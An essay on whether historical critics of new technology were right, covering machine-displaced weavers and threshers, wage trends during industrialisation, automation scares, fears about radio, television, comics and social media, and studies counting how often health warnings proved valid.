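Many weavers stayed in the trade for decades. Some hated factory discipline and preferred to be poor at home, where they could choose when to work and keep the family together. Others had little choice, because cotton factories did not begin hiring on a large scale until the 1820s and no other industry nearby was booming. Factory workers were not prospering either. Their real wages (adjusted for prices) fell by about 10 percent between 1806 and 1820.

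### Why Ricardo changed his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later he added a chapter to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy* saying he had changed his mind. He now thought that replacing workers with machines was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers."

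Ricardo's argument depended on a theory that employers paid wages out of a limited fund. If a manufacturer spent part of that fund on building a machine, less was left to pay workers. The machine might raise profits while the manufacturer hired fewer people. Ricardo considered this a special case and thought higher productivity would eventually lead to more saving and more demand for labor.

Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress helped persuade David Ricardo that machines could harm workers. He entered Parliament in 1819 and served on a committee on poor relief, and weavers were protesting loudly at the time. This is plausible, but nobody has found a document in which he gives that reason. He had also read a similar argument by the economist John Barton, though he rejected it in 1817.

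Modern economists have mostly given up the idea of a fixed wage fund, but Acemoglu and Johnson reach a similar conclusion in another way. They point out that what an employer will pay depends on how much one more worker would add to output, not on how much the average worker produces. Suppose ten weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day and an eleventh would add another 10. The owner replaces their looms with machines that make 200 yards and need only five workers. Output per worker rises from 10 yards to 40, but a sixth worker would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to raise wages to attract one.

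Automation can still raise wages if it makes a product so cheap that employers need many more people for the remaining jobs, as spinning machines did for weavers. Wages can also rise if new technology creates new kinds of work. Railways created jobs for drivers, engineers and clerks, but such jobs were not common until after about 1850. Acemoglu and Johnson add that workers need enough power to claim a share of the gains. Before 1832 fewer than a tenth of British men could vote, and for much of this period the law prevented workers from bargaining together.

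### Threshing and the riots of 1830

In winter, farm laborers separated grain from its husks by beating it with a hinged stick called a flail. The work was exhausting but provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. In August 1830, laborers in Kent began destroying the machines. Over the next two years there were more than 3,000 riots, arson attacks and other disturbances across 45 counties. Letters signed with the invented name Captain Swing announced many of them.

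Historians have also blamed the weather, a bad harvest, poor relief, revolutions abroad and the loss of common land for the unrest. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) wrote that the rioters were as angry about cheap Irish labor as about the machines. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) set out to measure the machines' part in the unrest. They searched almost 119,000 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned a threshing machine, such as notices of farms for sale. They added machines listed in official farming surveys and compared the machines' locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes.

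Riots broke out in 13.6 percent of parishes with no recorded machine and in 26.1 percent of those with at least one. That comparison might be misleading, because the places where farmers bought machines might have been restless anyway, or farmers might have avoided buying them where they expected trouble.

Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for something that affected where farmers used machines but would not otherwise cause riots, and they chose soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Clay parishes had fewer machines, and fewer riots in 1830. Before then they had been about as peaceful as other parishes, which suggests that soil affected rioting mainly through the machines. Using only the differences in machine use that soil could explain, the economists estimated that each extra recorded machine led to about 6.5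 more riots.

This number is too large to take literally, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots. It is inflated largely because newspapers mentioned few of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the estimate falls to roughly 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large. The soil method also cannot rule out every other difference between wheat districts and the rest, and the two economists lacked the data to test the effect of Irish immigration. But their evidence that machines were an important cause is much better than anything historians had before.

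Laborers were more likely to riot over machines when they had few other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the other half. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land that poor families had used to keep animals.

The laborers were also right about their winter work. In 1834, unemployment rose more from summer to winter in parishes with threshing machines than in other parishes, but it was no higher in summer. The machines had replaced hand threshing in winter but not harvest work in summer. In comments to the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth contrasted this with the loss of telephone operators' jobs. Most inventions affect a few percent of the workforce, but threshing had occupied much of the rural workforce for months.

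The riots probably slowed the machines' spread. Mokyr and colleagues, who generally doubt that machines caused much unemployment, call the riots one of the few cases in which political action held back mechanization. Hobsbawm also thought the riots held it back. The laborers suffered greatly for any delay. A special commission sentenced 252 people to death, although the authorities carried out only a few of the sentences.

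### A trade that declined more gently

Spinners, weavers and threshers are famous because they suffered, so they may give too dark a picture of how mechanization usually affects workers. Schneider himself calls hand spinning unusual because it employed so many people and the machines improved so quickly.

In English bootmaking, by contrast, existing workers rarely lost their work to machines. *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reproduces the abstract of a study that used more than 170 million individual census records from 1851 to 1911. As machines took over, 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared. The craft shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it.

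A bootmaker who predicted in 1851 that machines would destroy his craft would have been right, but he might still have kept his job until he retired. He was in a better position than a spinner because the change took decades and there were almost as many new jobs as old ones. Still, a boy who would have liked to be a bootmaker may not have been happy with the work he did instead.

### What happened to wages in general?

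The trades that machines destroyed employed only some of Britain's workers. If everyone else had quickly become richer, the critics would have been right about only a minority of workers. Historians have argued for decades about how soon most workers gained.

The best-known estimate comes from *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent but the average real wage by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and the real wage by 123 percent. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich while workers stayed poor.

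In Allen's explanation, new machines made capital more valuable, so profits rose first. Owners saved much of those profits and invested them in more machines and buildings. Around the middle of the century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to rise with productivity. On this account, the delay in wage growth was part of the process that later made workers richer, but people who worked only during the delay did not share in those gains.

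Other economists have disputed both numbers. Gregory Clark's figures imply that real earnings rose by 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840, about as fast as Allen thought output rose, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's figures imply a rise of 35 percent. Much of the disagreement is over prices, because a small change in the assumed cost of rent or bread makes a large difference over sixty years. Allen has given detailed reasons for preferring the gloomier figures, as have Acemoglu and Johnson.

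Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, accepted Allen's wage figures but used newer estimates of output. He found that between 1770 and 1820 output per worker rose only 16 percent and real earnings rose 12 percent. The gap between the two widened after 1820 but was small again by 1850. By his calculation, workers' share of national income rose slightly between 1800 and 1860, from 56 to 60 percent, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 44 percent. Crafts found that profits grew mainly at the expense of landlords.

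If Crafts is right, most workers gained little because the economy was growing slowly, not because factory owners were taking nearly all the gains. He also notes that the population was growing about three times as fast as it had before 1770. He estimates that such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries. Without the new machines, workers in 1820 might have been poorer than they were.

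Even on Clark's figures, average real wages hardly rose until well into the 1810s, and almost everyone agrees that they were rising steadily by the late 1830s. A man who started work in 1790 at the age of fifteen would have been over sixty by then. His town had probably become dirtier and more dangerous meanwhile. Voth, in a review that Mokyr and colleagues quote, concluded that workers had worked longer and harder in less healthy workplaces in return for their modest gains by 1850.

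Mokyr and colleagues accept that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. Supporters of new technology sometimes treat this long wait as a myth. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, attributes the idea to fashionable "detractors of capitalism," a label that does not fit Mokyr and colleagues.

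### The case that the fears were exaggerated

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, doubts that machines caused mass unemployment. He and his coauthors agree that domestic weavers and knitters lost their trades and saw their incomes fall. But they argue that the losses were limited, mostly lasted one generation, and were far smaller than the later gains.

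They point out that many workers complained about too much work, not too little. Labor leaders in the early nineteenth century campaigned against long factory hours, which would be hard to explain if machines had left most people idle. Weavers' children could take jobs in the mills, and after 1840 a growing number of displaced people emigrated to North America.

Mokyr and colleagues also explain why the gloomy predictions failed in the end. The machines of the time could replace strength and dexterity but not judgment, so factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants. Inventors also created new products, and with them new industries. A weaver's grandchild might become a telegraph operator, a job that no economist of 1820 could have predicted. By the late nineteenth century most economists had stopped worrying about the question. One of them, Arthur Hadley, observed in 1896 that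 employment had grown most in the industries where machinery had improved most.

The argument that workers were wrong is strong over the long run. Real wages more than doubled between 1840 and 1900, and the average worker's hours in the rich Western economies fell from about 2,950 a year in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998. Machines reduced the work each person had to do, but mostly through shorter hours rather than unemployment.

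The argument is weaker on what happened to people at the time. Factory workers with fourteen-hour days and former spinners with nothing to do lived in different parts of the country, so we can learn little about the second group from the complaints of the first. Acemoglu and Johnson, who are much more pessimistic than Mokyr about wages, also wrote that there was "no mass unemployment." None of them had Schneider's published article, whose parish survey is the best reason to think they were wrong about women.

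### The scares of the 1930s and 1960s

Fear of permanent unemployment returned during the Great Depression. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1930 that inventors were finding ways to save labor faster than employers could find new uses for it, but he thought this would pass. In 1935 Ewan Clague, a labor economist who later became the US commissioner of labor statistics, expected machines to go on displacing workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them, until age and death had removed the surplus of older workers. But Edna Lonigan, an economist at the Department of Labor, wrote in 1939 that unemployment had little to do with machines.

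Lonigan was right. About a quarter of the American workforce was unemployed in 1933, but hardly anyone was by 1944, when the government was buying huge quantities of weapons. Factories had kept their machines throughout. If machines had made the workers unnecessary, extra orders could not have put nearly all of them back to work. Unemployment stayed low after the war.

By the early 1960s computers had begun to control machinery, and American unemployment was above 5 percent. In March 1964 a group of academics, activists and writers, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution." Two of the three revolutions were in weapons and human rights, but most of the text was about the third, "cybernation," the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The signers predicted that industry would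 have almost unlimited productive capacity and need fewer and fewer people. They concluded that jobs could no longer be the main way of distributing income, and asked the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

Unemployment soon fell instead, to about 3.5 percent in 1969, when roughly eight million more people in the United States had jobs than in 1964. A tax cut and the Vietnam War helped create those jobs. Congress never passed the guaranteed income, the group's main recommendation, so that policy cannot explain why the forecast failed. In 1966 a national commission on automation concluded that the earlier unemployment had come mainly from weak demand. The commission agreed that technology eliminated particular jobs but did not think it was eliminating work overall.

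Jeremy Rifkin's *The End of Work* (1995) cited with approval a union leader's forecast that within thirty years as little as 2 percent of the world's workforce could produce everything people wanted. By 2025, nothing close to that had happened.

The people who made these forecasts were mostly economists and public intellectuals describing the whole economy. The spinners, weavers and farm laborers knew much less economics, but they were describing work they did every day, and they were right more often. They could see what a machine did to their own wages. Nobody could foresee the industries that would later employ their grandchildren, and the forecasters wrongly took this as evidence that no such industries would appear.

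| What the skeptic predicted | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Machines will destroy my trade | Hand spinning and handloom weaving disappeared, hand threshers lost much of their winter work, and craft bootmaking shrank | Right |
| I will be poorer for the rest of my working life | Handloom weavers' pay fell for decades and many spinners found little other work, but most bootmakers kept their jobs | Right for many weavers and spinners, wrong for most bootmakers |
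| Workers as a whole will be worse off within my lifetime | Average real wages rose slowly or not at all until the 1820s or 1830s, while city life became less healthy | Mostly wrong about pay, but right that many workers would wait decades for much benefit |
| In the long run machines will leave most workers poor or without work | Real wages more than doubled between 1840 and 1900, and the mass unemployment forecast in the 1930s and 1960s did not last or did not come | Wrong so far |

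## Were critics of new media wrong?

Economists can check fears about jobs against records of pay and employment. The effects of novels, radio, comics, television and social media on people's minds are harder to check, and most lists of past panics consist mainly of fears about such effects. Later research supports some warnings about broadcasting and politics but contradicts the fear that early television would hurt children's schoolwork. The best-known attack on comics relied on altered evidence, and researchers never properly tested many of the other fears.

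### Why the same worry returns

In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston, who had studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16, reported that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and in film. They consumed these stories, she wrote, "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink." The psychologist Amy Orben pointed out in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) that many parents today would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio play.

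Orben named her cycle after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to push a boulder up a hill forever. It begins when a new medium becomes popular and people blame it for something that already worries them, such as teenage violence. Politicians gain attention by taking up the cause but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have no general theory from earlier media, so they start with crude questions, such as whether radio makes children anxious. They later move on to better ones, such as which programs affect which children. But a newer medium arrives before they have finished, and the money and attention move to that. In 1951, a researcher was already complaining that "we seem to go through the same stages."

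Some psychologists take this history as evidence that the fears are groundless. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper on technophobia in psychology, holds that early concerns about a technology have repeatedly proved "overinflated and then inaccurate." Orben's account gives that claim little support, because researchers do not refute a fear by dropping the question half answered. Parents may have stopped worrying about radio only because they started worrying about television.

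People may also have stopped worrying about a new medium because they got used to it. In *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler found that people with personal experience of a technology are less inclined to believe that it corrupts the young. The two psychologists make no claim about whether any of the technologies is harmful. Familiarity would calm people either way, just as generations of children grew up around cigarette smoke without worrying about it.

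Economists have since studied some of the older media using natural experiments, in which an accident, such as a hill that blocks a broadcast signal, keeps a medium from some people but not from others who are otherwise similar.

### Radio and political violence

In the 1930s many people feared that radio would help demagogues. A group of Americans founded the Institute for Propaganda Analysis in 1937 to teach the public how to resist them. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) tested the fear about radio in the obvious case, Germany, by comparing places with good radio reception to places without it.

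Until 1933 the German government controlled political news on the radio and slanted it against the Nazis, whose vote grew more slowly where reception was good. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the stations, and by the election on 5 March this effect had disappeared. Later, radio propaganda helped the party recruit members and led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities. The broadcasts worked best where antisemitism was already strong and backfired in places with little history of it.

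The critics were therefore right that radio could help a dictator, although it had helped his opponents until he seized it. Radio was also far from decisive, since the Nazi share of the vote rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 37.3 percent in July 1932 while radio was working against the party. The economists also had no record of who listened, so they had to infer who could have listened from signal strength.

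In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority killed at least half a million people, most of them members of the Tutsi minority, in about a hundred days. A private radio station, RTLM, urged them on. Rwanda is hilly, so one village could pick up the station while another nearby could not. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared such villages by how many people local courts later prosecuted for taking part in the violence. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10 percent of the violence, to the station. Much of this effect was indirect, as more militia violence came from people in neighboring villages joining in than from people who could hear the broadcasts.

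Critics of this estimate object that people who could receive the signal did not necessarily listen, and that the study takes too little account of how Rwandans used radio. In a reanalysis, adding radio reception to the model did not improve its predictions of violence in places left out of the calculation. The political scientist Scott Straus, who interviewed convicted killers, concluded that men took part mainly because other men pressured them face to face. His conclusion is compatible with radio having a large indirect effect, but it makes the 10 percent figure uncertain. Even if the true effect were a tenth of the estimate, radio would account for about 5,000 perpetrators.

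During the killing, Roméo Dallaire, the commander of the UN peacekeepers, wanted the station jammed. American officials considered it but decided it would be expensive and legally doubtful. If the station mattered even half as much as the study suggests, failing to act on the warning had terrible consequences.

Evidence about German and Rwandan propaganda doesn't show whether detective serials made American children nervous, as Preston claimed, and nobody has found a natural experiment that does.

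### Television in the classroom and at the polls

Television set off the same argument about violence that radio had. An American government task force called television a major contributor to violent behavior, although earlier research had found no increase in children's aggression. Orben reports that a 1989 editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* urged professionals not to play down television's influence just because statistically sound research was missing. That may be reasonable advice for a cautious parent, but no evidence could disprove such a warning.

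The fear that television would make children do worse at school is easier to test. American regulators stopped licensing new stations between 1948 and 1952, so some cities got television years later than others. In 1965 a national survey tested more than 300,000 pupils aged about 11, 14 and 17. *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2007) compares the gap between older and younger pupils' scores in cities that got television early and late. In the early cities, both the 11-year-olds and the 17-year-olds had grown up with television, but in the late cities the 17-year-olds had spent their preschool years without it. If television damaged learning, the younger pupils in the late cities should have scored further behind the older ones, after allowing for age, than those in the early cities did.

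The study's best estimate was that each extra year of preschool television raised later test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread.) The results ruled out harm greater than about 0.03 standard deviations a year. Four years of harm at that limit would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 45th, so the findings are consistent with a modest loss but not with the severe damage critics feared. The gains were largest for children whose families did not mainly speak English at home, perhaps because television exposed them to more English.

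The study covered 1950s programs and measured test scores, not aggression or patience. Television seems to have had a different effect in another country with other programs.

In *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985), the American critic Neil Postman warned that television was turning politics and other serious matters into entertainment. The spread of Silvio Berlusconi's commercial network, Mediaset, across Italy in the early 1980s came close to a test of this, because it reached some towns years before others. According to *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2015), the network showed only light entertainment until 1985, so viewers in the towns it reached first got several extra years of game shows and soap operas but no extra political messages.

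Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, and people with early access to the network were more likely to vote for his party. In the 2019 version of their article, Durante and colleagues reported that the effect lasted five elections. It was strongest among people who had been very young or already old when the network arrived, two groups that watched a lot of television. Those who had watched as children also scored lower on cognitive tests as adults and took less part in civic life. The economists think these differences made them more receptive to Berlusconi's simple, populist language.

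The effect on the vote was only about a percentage point, in an election in which Berlusconi's party won 21 percent. Berlusconi owned the network, and some viewers may have felt grateful to him or liked a familiar name, though that would not explain their weaker test results. Postman's warning looks partly right for Italy, but on a much smaller scale than he imagined.

The American and Italian results need not conflict. A child in 1950s Ohio may have watched television instead of doing nothing in particular, while an Italian child may have watched Mediaset instead of reading, playing outside, or watching the more serious programs on public television. Whether television harms children seems to depend on which programs they watch and what they would otherwise be doing, and a critic who says only that "television" harms them has specified neither.

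### Comics, novels and bad evidence

Fredric Wertham, the psychiatrist who led the campaign against comics, seemed credible. He ran a low-cost clinic in Harlem, and his testimony helped overturn school segregation in Delaware. In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), he used the cases of young patients to argue that comics contributed to delinquency. The US Senate held televised hearings the same year, and frightened publishers adopted the Comics Code, which got rid of most horror and crime titles.

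Almost sixty years later, the library scholar Carol Tilley visited Wertham's archive to look for letters from librarians. By the end of her first day, she recalled on Boing Boing (2013), she had noticed that his sources did not match his book. Some of his evidence was sound, but she found more inconsistencies as she kept looking.

Tilley published her findings in 2012. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*, Wertham had changed children's ages, distorted what they said and left out other causes of their behavior. For example, he linked one thirteen-year-old girl's truancy to her admiration for a jungle heroine but did not mention that she belonged to a gang and had run away from home. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Wertham, Fredric* quotes Tilley's conclusion that he had "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence."

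Wertham's altered evidence does not prove that comics were harmless, but his argument would have been weak even if he had reported every case honestly. Most American children read comics in the early 1950s, so a psychiatrist who saw only troubled children would have found that nearly all of them were readers, whatever effect comics had. Wertham needed to compare his patients with similar children who seldom read comics, or at least with readers who stayed out of trouble.

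After publishers cleaned up their comics, teenage violence remained a problem, and people later blamed television and video games for it. That counts slightly against Wertham's argument about comics, though too much else changed in those years for it to be a good test.

The claims of critics of novels are even harder to test. In 1775 the city of Leipzig banned Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* for fear that readers would copy the hero's suicide. Stories of imitators circulated, but nobody kept figures that could show whether suicides had risen. In 1974 the sociologist David Phillips found that suicides in the United States increased after newspapers reported one on the front page, and he called this the Werther effect. His finding makes the old fear more plausible but does not confirm it, because a news report of a real death may affect people differently from a novel.

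### Social media and mental health

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other American colleges in stages before opening to the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this gradual spread as a natural experiment. They compared how students' answers to a national health survey changed at colleges that had just got Facebook with how they changed over the same months at colleges that did not yet have it.

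Students' mental health worsened after Facebook arrived, by about 0.085 standard deviations on an index of symptoms. The economists estimate that this is a little over a fifth of the harm done by losing a job. More students also said that poor mental health was affecting their studies. The most likely reason was that they were comparing themselves unfavorably with other people. This is some of the best evidence that social media can do harm, but it concerns college students using an early website, before most people had smartphones. Today's teenagers watching endless short videos could be better or worse off than those students were.

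The strongest evidence on the other side comes from large surveys. In 2019 Orben and the psychologist Andrew Przybylski analyzed data on more than 350,000 teenagers in Britain and the United States. They ran the calculation in thousands of reasonable ways so that they could not pick the one they liked. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the differences in well-being. Future's *Amy Orben wanted to answer a very modern question* repeats a popular comparison from their results, that eating potatoes is linked to well-being nearly as strongly. *Future* was a magazine published by Marc Andreessen's investment firm, which had an interest in reassuring readers, but the comparison is accurate.

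These surveys record who uses technology and how they feel, so they cannot separate cause from effect. A teenager may go online because they are lonely, for example. In 2023, Przybylski and Matti Vuorre instead compared Facebook's growth with well-being in 72 countries and found no sign of widespread psychological harm. But national averages could easily hide harm to one age group.

Experiments are better at showing cause and effect. In an experiment published in 2025 by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues, people gave up Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 American election, while a comparison group gave it up for only one week. Those who took the longer break scored better on a combined index of self-reported happiness, anxiety and depression, by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The volunteers were adults, and a user who quits alone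 may gain less than one whose whole school quits.

The psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments on social media and mental health and found an average effect of about 0.09 standard deviations. He considered this too small to distinguish from zero and concluded that the experiments do not show harm. His critics replied that he had combined experiments of very different quality, including some in which people gave up social media for only a day or so and may have been suffering from withdrawal.

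The two sides disagree less about the numbers than their conclusions suggest. A share of 0.4 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, so nearly all of these estimates lie between 0.04 and 0.09. They measure different things and should not be averaged, but none of them is large. It is harder to say whether such an effect matters. Suppose 10 percent of students at a college of 10,000 have symptoms bad enough to need treatment, and everyone's symptoms then worsen by 0.085 standard deviations. If symptoms follow a bell curve, the share needing treatment rises to about 11.6 percent. That is about 160 more students, enough for a college counselor to notice even though most students would not.

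An average may also hide a few people who suffer badly and others who benefit. Recent research looks more closely at who is at risk. Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health*, reports that the age at which children start, their parents and their schools may matter as much as restricting access. But parents who make their children wait probably differ from other parents in many ways, so it is hard to separate the effect of the delay from that of the rest of the upbringing.

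### Australia's age limit and the American courts

On 10 December 2025, Australia began requiring the main social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Most younger teenagers are still on the platforms so far, so researchers don't yet have the excellent natural experiment that removing most of them would provide.

The online safety regulator's first follow-up compared December with March. It covered 803 children aged 10 to 15, according to CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*. The share with an account fell from 52.4 percent to 42.1 percent. But the share who used a platform, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 percent to 81.5 percent, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The regulator blamed the platforms for failing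 to check ages properly.

*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 408 adolescents before the law took effect and three months afterward. More than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, some through fake accounts or the accounts of friends and family. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds. In August, CNA's *Social media use on the rise among Australian under-16s despite ban* (2026) reported that data from a parental-control app showed use rising among both 10- to 12-year-olds and 13- to 15-year-olds, though families who install such an app are hardly typical.

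These results provide a good deal of evidence about enforcement but almost none about mental health. Suppose that giving up social media improves a child's mental health by 0.1 standard deviations, slightly more than the estimates above. If only 4.4 percent of children give it up, the average for all children improves by less than 0.005, too small a change for a survey of 803 children to detect. People who expect the law to fail may eventually cite unchanged rates of depression as proof that social media was harmless, but they would be wrong to do so unless many more children had stopped using it.

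American courts have gone further than the scientists. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that YouTube and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their products as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). A judge later let the $6 million verdict stand, and both companies have appealed. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states that it had designed its platforms to addict children and hidden the dangers (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

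The cases are better evidence about how the companies behaved than about what social media does to teenagers in general. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies had harmed one person, which is possible even if the average user comes to little harm. The settlement ended the states' trial after a week, before the jury reached a verdict. The sum is large, but it is only about a month of Meta's revenue, and a company might pay that much to avoid the risk of losing more.

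### Which warnings held up?

Most of these warnings were vague, so the verdicts below apply to the version that researchers were able to test.

| Warning | Best later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Novels will drive readers to madness or suicide | Stories from the time, and later research on newspaper reports | Never tested |
| Radio crime dramas will damage children's health | Preston's own study | Never properly tested |
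| Radio will help demagogues | Natural experiments in Germany and Rwanda | Held, though the effect depended on who ran the stations and who was listening |
| Comics cause delinquency | Wertham's altered cases | Unsupported, but never properly tested |
| Television will make children do worse at school | Natural experiment in American cities | Failed for preschool viewing in the 1950s |
| Television entertainment will weaken civic life | Natural experiment in Italy | Held there, with a small effect on votes |
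| Social media harms young people's mental health | Facebook's spread across colleges, experiments and large surveys | Small average harm is likely, and large average harm looks unlikely; the effect on younger teenagers is unsettled |

The two warnings that held up best were about politics, while collections of old panics mostly feature fears about children. The political warnings may have held up better partly because politics is easier to study. Governments record votes and prosecutions, and schools record test scores, but nobody in 1941 measured how well children slept or how long they could sit still.

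## How often were warnings right when researchers counted?

The warnings discussed so far became famous or happened to be testable, so they can't show how often warnings are right. In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), the sociologist Allan Mazur judged 18 of 31 old health warnings to be valid. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner examined 88 cases that other people had called needless regulation, and agreed that only four were. Both results are evidence against the claim that warnings are nearly always wrong. But neither gives a base rate for warnings in general, and 4 in 88 is easy to misread.

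### Mazur's 31 health warnings

Mazur took his cases from Edward Lawless's *Technology and Social Shock* (1977), which describes 45 episodes in which news about a technology alarmed part of the public. In the 1970s Lawless and his team found more than 200 such episodes since the Second World War and picked the 45 to study closely. They meant the 45 to be representative but followed no strict rule in choosing them. They left out transport accidents, industrial fires, unsafe workplaces and almost everything involving government security.

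Mazur re-examined 31 of these cases, all health warnings from 1948 to 1971. RFF's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), a notice for a talk he gave, mentions asbestos, thalidomide, the insecticide DDT, X-rays, birth control pills, mercury pollution and the sweetener cyclamate. He wanted old cases because scientists had had 30 to 50 years to work out which dangers were real, and had changed their minds about many of the dangers since Lawless wrote.

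He expected some critics to say that any verdict would be political, since opponents of a technology tend to rate its dangers higher than its supporters do. He replied that scientists eventually agree about most alleged hazards. They now agree that CFCs destroy ozone, for example, and have found no support for the claim that power lines noticeably increase leukemia.

According to the journalist J. W. Anderson's review in *Resources* of Mazur's book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur found that 18 of 31 warnings, or 58 percent, were valid. That is a small sample. If it were a random sample of similar warnings, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share that were valid would run from about 41 to 74 percent. The result is therefore compatible with most such warnings being false or with nearly three quarters being true, but not with nearly all being false.

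The interval allows only for chance, though, and Lawless's sample was not random. His team left out unsafe workplaces, where people have often warned of real dangers, which may have made the share of valid warnings too low. On the other hand, companies in the 1950s could sell new drugs and chemicals after much less testing than regulators require today, so there may have been more undiscovered dangers to warn about than there are now.

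### Early signs of a true warning

Mazur also wanted to know whether anyone could have told the true warnings from the false ones at the start. For each case he recorded who first raised the alarm, what biases its main backers had and how journalists covered it.

The clearest sign that a warning was true was that it reached the press as normal research from a recognized institution. Such warnings were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizens' groups. Warnings that appeared on their own were also true more often than those that appeared when the public was already worrying about other health threats.

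Mazur called a warning "hyped" if its sources or journalists had made unusual efforts to publicize it. Hyped warnings were right about as often as the others, so in these cases heavy news coverage was not a good reason to believe or dismiss a warning.

DDT was a major exception. In *Silent Spring* (1962), Rachel Carson warned that DDT and other pesticides were killing wildlife and might be killing people. According to Resources, she had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen, not as a researcher at an institution. Her warning also followed a false alarm over weedkiller on cranberries and a true one over thalidomide. Someone using Mazur's signs in 1962 would have given her book little credit, but she was right about the wildlife. The World Health Organization's cancer agency did not classify DDT as probably carcinogenic to humans until 2015.

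The arguments people made were not much help either in telling which warnings were right. In *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?* (1996), Mazur compared the American movements of the 1950s against fluoridated drinking water and open-air nuclear testing. The first was mostly on the political right and the second on the left, and few people joined both. But both made nearly the same case, that the authorities were exposing everyone to small doses of something known to be dangerous in large ones, that it would become concentrated in living things, and that it would cause cancer. Later evidence has supported the fear of fallout much better than the fear of fluoride at the levels used in tap water.

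Mazur still thought that fluoridation's opponents deserved a better reputation. American health officials began a ten-year trial in 1945 but gave in to enthusiasts and endorsed fluoridation before the trial ended. He wrote that, by the standards of the 1990s, promoting fluoridation as early as 1951 on such thin evidence was reckless. Some opponents were fanatics, and one sociological study joked about claims that fluoride made people susceptible to communism and nymphomania. Others were scientists and doctors with sensible questions about long-term exposure, but supporters succeeded in portraying all opponents as extremists. Such framing bias can be unfair even to people whose warning turns out to be mostly wrong.

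Mazur's signs rest on few cases. Dividing 31 warnings by source leaves perhaps fifteen in each group, so changing two or three verdicts could noticeably strengthen or weaken the pattern. Finding the same pattern in a new set of warnings would make it more convincing.

### The 88 alleged cases of needless regulation

The other count grew out of a dispute over the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious possible danger before scientists are certain of it. Critics say the principle leads to many rules against dangers that don't exist. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a book about warnings that governments had failed to act on in time. Its editors invited industry representatives to send examples of the opposite mistake but received none they considered suitable.

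Hansen and colleagues then searched for such examples themselves by reading the literature and interviewing people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. About a third of their 88 cases came at least partly from an earlier edition of the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997). The council, which has taken money from industry, had chosen scares that drew wide attention and then ended.

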